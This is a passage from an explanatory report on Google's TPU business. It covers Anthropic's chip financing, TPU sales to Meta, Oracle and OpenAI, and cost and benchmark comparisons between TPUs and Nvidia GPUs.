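Notes that Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement carry a rate of 13%, which would bring the same debt to about $1.90 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic stock, so Broadcom could end up with shares instead of money. Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices and the price per pod of chips in the public contracts.

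As of the prospectus, Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before its shares went on sale. But it had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and KSL reports that it may have to add more. Certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes, so the arrangement is more useful for managing cash while the business grows than as protection in a crisis.

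### From renting to selling

Google first moved beyond its own data centres by working with smaller cloud companies. In August and September 2025 it agreed to guarantee billions of dollars in rent for one of them, Fluidstack, at sites owned by two former bitcoin-mining specialists, TeraWulf in New York State and Cipher Mining in Texas. The guarantees made it easier for the site owners to borrow and build. In September, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had been asking small cloud companies to host TPUs and that Fluidstack had agreed to do so in New York.

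When a smaller cloud company hosts TPUs, Google or an investment vehicle may still own them. In a sale, the customer or its financing company buys the machines, and someone other than Google has to find the building and the electricity. Google collects rent over several years but receives most of the revenue from a hardware sale on delivery. Ghoshal reported that Google had begun delivering hardware to customers' own data centres by July 2026.

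Meta differs from the other customers because it has enormous data centres of its own. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing renting TPUs in 2026 and installing them in its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a rental deal worth billions of dollars. Meta has since reportedly started using TPUs for regular work rather than just tests. That is better evidence of adoption than the size of the contract, though it doesn't show how much of Meta's computing runs on TPUs.

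Oracle plans to offer the TPU 8t and 8i through its own cloud from 2027. Its customers could then rent TPUs without dealing with Google Cloud, which competes with Oracle. Google's own cloud customers are still waiting for the same chips.

There is less evidence about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs. OpenAI replied within days that it was testing some of them and had no plans to use them at scale. In October 2026, OpenAI was reported to be planning to buy TPUs. That would be a big change, but the reports were of a plan, not a signed order.

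| Customer or partner | Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to one million TPUs, from the October 2025 deal | Signed, with delivery under way |
| Anthropic | About 3.5 gigawatts, from the April 2026 deal | Signed, with delivery due from 2027 |
| Anthropic | More TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Committed, with the amount still an estimate |
| Customers with their own data centres | TPU hardware from Google | First systems delivered in 2026 |
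| Meta | Rental of TPUs | Reportedly signed and in production use |
| Oracle | TPU 8t and 8i in its cloud from 2027 | Announced |
| OpenAI | Rental in 2025 | Reported; OpenAI confirmed only tests |
| OpenAI | Purchase of TPUs | Reported only |

### Google as supplier, investor and competitor

Google sells Anthropic computing power while competing with it for users and business customers. Google also owns part of Anthropic, uses its models, and takes a fee for selling Claude through Google Cloud.

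In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares. According to Zinner, it also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request through December 2030, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Anthropic had drawn none of this by 30 June. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, which would reduce the $20 billion by up to the same amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) found no sign in the filing that Google had used the option. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99%, but Google can waive the cap.

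Critics of such deals worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. The worry is partly justified here, since Google's $10 billion purchase and the further $20 billion together equal about a quarter of Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $69.8 billion of commitments for the year from 30 September 2026 slightly exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could cover those commitments even if its growth stalled.

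The more serious conflict is over who gets chips when there aren't enough. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Anthropic adds that they may learn things about its business and computing needs that could help them compete. The warning is consistent with Pichai's statement in April that Google's own AI lab comes first when capacity is scarce. It isn't evidence that Google has withheld anything, because companies list many risks in a prospectus that never happen.

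Anthropic's contracts give it some protection, since a serious failure to deliver could release it from its minimum payments. The contracts may help less if Anthropic suddenly needs more computing power than it ordered, or wants a new chip as soon as Google's own researchers have it. A shortage is a realistic worry, because Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available computing power and that it has underestimated its needs before.

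Google has an obvious financial reason to supply a competitor like Anthropic. If it refused, Anthropic could buy from Amazon or rent Nvidia hardware, so Google would lose much of the revenue to its rivals without necessarily slowing Anthropic down. Google is also a shareholder in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well. Larger orders spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips, and outside users give programmers a reason to make their software work on TPUs.

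Selling hardware also appeals to a company short of data-centre space, because the buyer provides the building and power. But if factories can't make enough chips, each TPU that goes to a customer's site is one that Google can't use itself.

Labs protect themselves by using several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and has invested for years in software that assigns each job to a suitable type. Besides its Google contract, it has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it has an arrangement worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX. The SpaceX deal is the easiest to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Meta also hedges by buying GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and designing its own chips.

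Anthropic also wants to rely less on its competitors' clouds. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it secures dedicated data centres first and leases chips for them later. The first such site opened in 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub, a building can take whichever chips are available when it is ready, but the largest chip lease so far is for TPUs. This arrangement makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's data centres, but it still needs Google to keep designing competitive chips, and it now depends heavily on Broadcom to supply them. Anthropic warns in the same prospectus that Broadcom's double role as hardware supplier and source of finance also creates "potential conflicts of interest".

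## How do TPUs compare with Nvidia's hardware on cost and scale?

Ironwood and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, have almost the same peak speed, and Ironwood is cheaper to rent at Google's list prices. Whether it does more work per dollar depends on how much of that peak a customer's software reaches, how much precision the model needs and what discount the customer can negotiate. Google links far more chips directly than Nvidia does, which matters a great deal for some jobs and hardly at all for others.

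### Google's comparisons of 2017 and 2023

Google's engineers have published two detailed comparisons with Nvidia. The first, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), compared v1 with the K80, a card with two GPU chips, on six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. A v1 chip ran them 13 times as fast as a K80 chip on average, or 15 times as fast when the engineers weighted each network by how much Google used it. The results ranged from no advantage on one network to a 60-fold advantage on another.

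Limits on response time explain part of the gap. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could do that only by handling 16 requests at a time, which held it to 37% of its best throughput. The TPU could handle 200 at a time and reached 80% of its best.

Google wouldn't publish what it paid for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as an Nvidia K80 server.

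Google chose both the tests and the chip it compared v1 with, Nvidia's K80. It ran the K80 without Boost mode, which raises the clock speed, and left out Nvidia's newer P40, which had about half of v1's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The engineers replied that the P40 wasn't available in early 2015, and that Boost mode improved performance per watt by a factor of only 1.1 on the one network they tried. Those answers are reasonable for judging whether Google was right to build v1, but they were little use to a buyer in 2017, who could get a P40 but not a v1.

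The second comparison used MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit their own results under common rules. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compared 4,096 v4 chips with a similar number of Nvidia A100s. The TPUs trained BERT, a language model, 1.15 times as fast and ResNet, an image model, 1.67 times as fast, even though the A100 had a 13% higher peak speed. In separate 64-chip runs, the A100 drew 1.9 times as much power as v4 on BERT and 1.3 times as much on ResNet. Judging by these speed and power ratios, v4 did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both tests.

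The TPU v4 comparison also left out a rival, the H100, which Nvidia had announced in 2022. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that the big cloud providers still didn't offer the H100 when the paper was finished, and that it should be compared with a later TPU. The choice of tests is a bigger weakness. MLPerf lets companies decide which tests to enter and how many chips to use, and the BERT and ResNet models were far smaller than the large language models that already made up 31% of Google's training on TPU v4.

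### Chip against chip

The table compares current chips at the same precision. The Nvidia speeds are Nvidia's own ratings and exclude the "sparsity" feature, which doubles some advertised peaks by skipping zeros. The Blackwell memory sizes come from Google Cloud, which rents out those GPUs. Rubin is the GPU in Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

| Chip | FP8 peak, petaFLOPS | FP4 peak, petaFLOPS | HBM | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
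|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 | No native FP4 | 192 GB | 7.4 |
| B200 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 GB | 8 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 5 | 15 | 279 GB | 8 |
| TPU 8t | About 6.3 (estimate) | 12.6 | 216 GB | 6.5 |
| TPU 8i | About 10.1 (press report) | 10.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 35 for training, 50 for inference | 288 GB | 22 |

Ironwood and the B200 are nearly equally fast at FP8, but only the B200 can double its speed at FP4. Nvidia has a large lead among the newer chips. Rubin's peak training speed is about 2.8 times the 8t's, and it reads its memory 3.4 times as fast. Its peak inference speed is five times the 8i's. The 8i Max would narrow that gap considerably, though mostly by putting two chips in one package.

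A per-chip comparison can mislead because a Rubin GPU contains two large processor dies, and customers care about what they get for their money or electricity. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* that a large buyer pays about $3.61 an hour to own and run a Rubin GPU, roughly twice the $1.73 for a B200. Rubin has nearly four times the B200's FP4 training speed. Google hasn't published prices for the 8t or 8i, so outsiders can't yet make the same calculation for them.

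### Pods against racks

Nvidia's largest standard group is the NVL72, a rack in which switches connect 72 GPUs. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, the same number as 128 of those racks. But each Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the rest of its rack, compared with 600 for an Ironwood chip. Data between GPUs in the rack passes through only one layer of switches, while data between the most distant chips in a full Ironwood pod may need 32 hops, even if Google arranges the torus as compactly as possible.

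Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that in their forthcoming network tests, the TPU's torus often has less delay than Nvidia's switches on the small messages that mixture-of-experts models send, even though the torus can require more hops.

Linking more chips together helps most with models that are too big for a few chips. In SemiAnalysis' figures for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a million tokens (word fragments) cost $0.009 on a 72-GPU GB300 rack with hundreds of simultaneous requests, compared with $0.037 on B300 servers, which link only eight GPUs. When users wanted the fastest answers and the rack handled about one request at a time, it cost almost 50% more per token than the smaller servers. Some of the difference may come from software, and the test covers only the step from eight GPUs to 72, so it doesn't show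 what a model would gain from thousands.

Jouppi and colleagues at Google simulated a TPU v4 machine with direct links only within groups of eight chips, and InfiniBand, a network common in GPU clusters, between the groups. Exchanges of data took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long as on the real v4. But chips spend only part of their time communicating, so the engineers thought a whole training job might slow down by as little as 10%. They cared more about the other benefits of the v4's optical switches, such as working around broken machines.

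Most jobs are also much smaller than a pod. On one day in November 2022, about 43% of v4 slices had 64 chips or fewer and would have fitted inside an NVL72 rack. But if small and large jobs ran equally long, those slices took up only about 3% of the chips in use, while slices of 2,048 chips or more took up over half. So the size of the pod matters to a lab training a leading model, but not to a typical user.

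Both companies use slower networks to connect pods or racks. Nvidia's customers connect racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet, and xAI joined 100,000 Nvidia GPUs into one cluster in 2024. Google's equivalent for the 8t is Virgo, which Gupta and Mugazambi say can carry 47 million gigabits a second across more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 full pods. Google promises up to four times Ironwood's data-centre bandwidth, which would give each 8t about 50 gigabytes a second. That is about a twenty-fourth of the bandwidth of its direct links, so developers still have to plan which parts of a job cross between pods.

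The million-chip training cluster that Google advertises would need seven or eight Virgo networks. Google hasn't identified a cluster of that size or a model trained on one, so the figure is best read as a design limit. Virgo's 134,000-chip figure is best read the same way until customers can use the 8t.

### What a useful calculation costs

For a rough comparison of rental costs, divide the hourly price by the speed the chip actually sustains:

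$$\text{cost per petaFLOPS-hour}=\frac{\text{price per chip-hour}}{\text{peak petaFLOPS}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

Redress Compliance's *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good* lists Ironwood in Google's Iowa region at $12.00 per chip-hour on demand, $6.00 with flex-start, and $5.40 with a three-year commitment. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists a flex-start price of $64.44 an hour for a machine with eight B200s, or $8.06 per GPU. Google Cloud scheduled an update to its flex-start prices for November 2026, so current prices may differ.

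At FP8, the sums come out like this:

| Utilisation | Ironwood at $6.00 | B200 at $8.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $4.33 | $5.97 |
| 50% | $2.60 | $3.58 |

Ironwood is 27% cheaper than the B200 at equal utilisation, so it breaks even at about 73% of the B200's utilisation. A team that gets 50% utilisation on a B200 but only 30% on Ironwood pays less on the B200.

A gap that wide is quite possible for a team new to TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues made a language model train 2.3 times as fast on 512 v4 chips by changing how a novice had divided it among them. Even an expert's setup for GPT-3 could be improved 1.2-fold. But they also reported that one large language model averaged about 60% of v4's peak speed. Google hasn't published a comparable figure for Ironwood, but Google Cloud reports that useful arithmetic across its fleet rose fivefold from v5p to Ironwood. Peak BF16 speed rose by the same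 factor, so Google's own utilisation may have stayed about the same.

The ranking also depends on the job. If a model works well at FP4, the B200's cost at 50% utilisation falls to $1.79, well below Ironwood's. If memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, as it often is when a chatbot writes its answer, peak arithmetic speed hardly matters, and Ironwood costs about 20% less than the B200 per unit of bandwidth.

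A private discount of 27% on the B200, with no discount on Ironwood, would eliminate Ironwood's advantage in the table. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on negotiating such discounts, expects customers spending over $1 million a year to get 40% to 50% off. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 per Ironwood chip-hour, less than a seventh of the on-demand price. If that estimate is roughly right, the cost of renting the same TPU can differ far more between two customers than list-price costs differ between the TPU and the GPU.

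Nvidia's customers can bargain too, using TPUs as leverage. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) joke in the subtitle of *TPUv7* that the more TPUs the big labs buy, the more they save on GPUs.

### Measured results and advertised ones

Google's latest performance-per-dollar claims compare its new chips with Ironwood, its own earlier chip, so they don't show whether TPUs are better value than Nvidia's hardware. Gupta and Mugazambi say the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, and the 8i up to 1.8 times Ironwood's inference performance per dollar. Like the claim of nearly three times the performance per pod, the training figure may compare the 8t's FP4 peak with Ironwood's FP8 peak, since the ratio of those peaks is also 2.7.

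Customer stories published by Google are weaker evidence still. Google Cloud reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, runs research workloads on Ironwood two to four times as fast and at 30% lower cost, but it doesn't name the hardware Citadel used before. If Citadel was using ordinary processors or old GPUs, the result has little bearing on a choice between Ironwood and a B200.

The best evidence so far comes from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, which in September 2026 produced the first third-party inference results for Ironwood. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, at FP8 on Ironwood, B200 and B300 chips. They calculated costs from what a large lab would pay to own the hardware, which by their figures is about $1.21 an hour for Ironwood.

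| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in a test with 256 simultaneous requests | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Ironwood was slower than the GPUs at most settings, and its cost advantage came from being cheaper to own. At the slower speed of 20 tokens a second, it produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, though users waited longer for an answer to begin. At the flex-start prices above, Ironwood's cost per token at that speed would be 29% below the B200's, a slightly smaller advantage than owners get.

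Nvidia won in some settings. The B200 was cheaper when the typical response took around 30 seconds, and Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia keeps its lead when its GPUs run at FP4, at some loss of quality. GB300 racks performed about 30% better per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. That test favoured Nvidia on software, because the racks used separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, a method Google hadn't yet fully optimised for outside customers. But it favoured Google on price, because it priced Ironwood at $1.03 an hour, SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimate of Google's own cost.

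The test covered only one model, which Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning. The prompts were random text of a fixed length, without the shared history that real conversations and AI agents build up. The results show what Ironwood can do with expert help, and a customer bringing an unusual model should expect lower performance.

An earlier benchmark, by contrast, strongly favored Nvidia. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, divided rental prices by measured output for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. AIgazine reported that the cost per million tokens was $1.06 on Nvidia's H100 and $5.13 on Trillium. A Trillium chip has only 32 GB of memory, so at 16 bits per weight the model needs at least five of them, compared with two H100s. The result shows that a TPU at list price can cost much more than an Nvidia chip when the model doesn't suit it, but it provides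 little evidence about Ironwood, which has six times as much memory as Trillium and newer software.

### Nvidia's reply

In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, Nvidia said publicly that it was pleased by Google's success and still supplied Google, but was "a generation ahead of the industry". It argued mainly that its GPUs are more flexible, because they run every AI model and are available wherever people do computing, whereas custom chips suit particular frameworks or tasks.

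The first part of that argument has a basis in the hardware. Ironwood's multiplier grids are 256 cells wide, and a matrix that doesn't fill them leaves cells multiplying by zero. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, whose attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones) work in blocks of 128, which caps the grid at 50% of its peak for those calculations. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses blocks of 64, which caps it at 25%. GPUs work on much smaller tiles, so they lose almost nothing. A model that fits the grid takes weeks to tune for TPUs, while one that doesn't fit needs new low-level code just to match a GPU.

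Software developers also tend to support Nvidia's hardware first. vLLM and SGLang, for example, usually support a new model on Nvidia GPUs the day it comes out. TorchTPU should make supporting new models on TPUs easier, though companies still have to replace their CUDA code.

Nvidia's GPUs are clearly more widely available than TPUs. Every major cloud company rents them out, and customers can buy them for their own buildings. A company that builds on TPUs has far fewer places to go if Google raises prices or runs short. Nvidia's wider availability is therefore worth paying something for, but cost-per-token figures don't include that value.

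Google's purchases partly support Nvidia's case. Google bought GPUs to train its models while it was developing TPU v1, and it now rents out several generations of them, including GB300 racks. But by 2022 it was doing more than 90% of its own training on TPUs, so it probably buys most of its Nvidia hardware because cloud customers ask for it.
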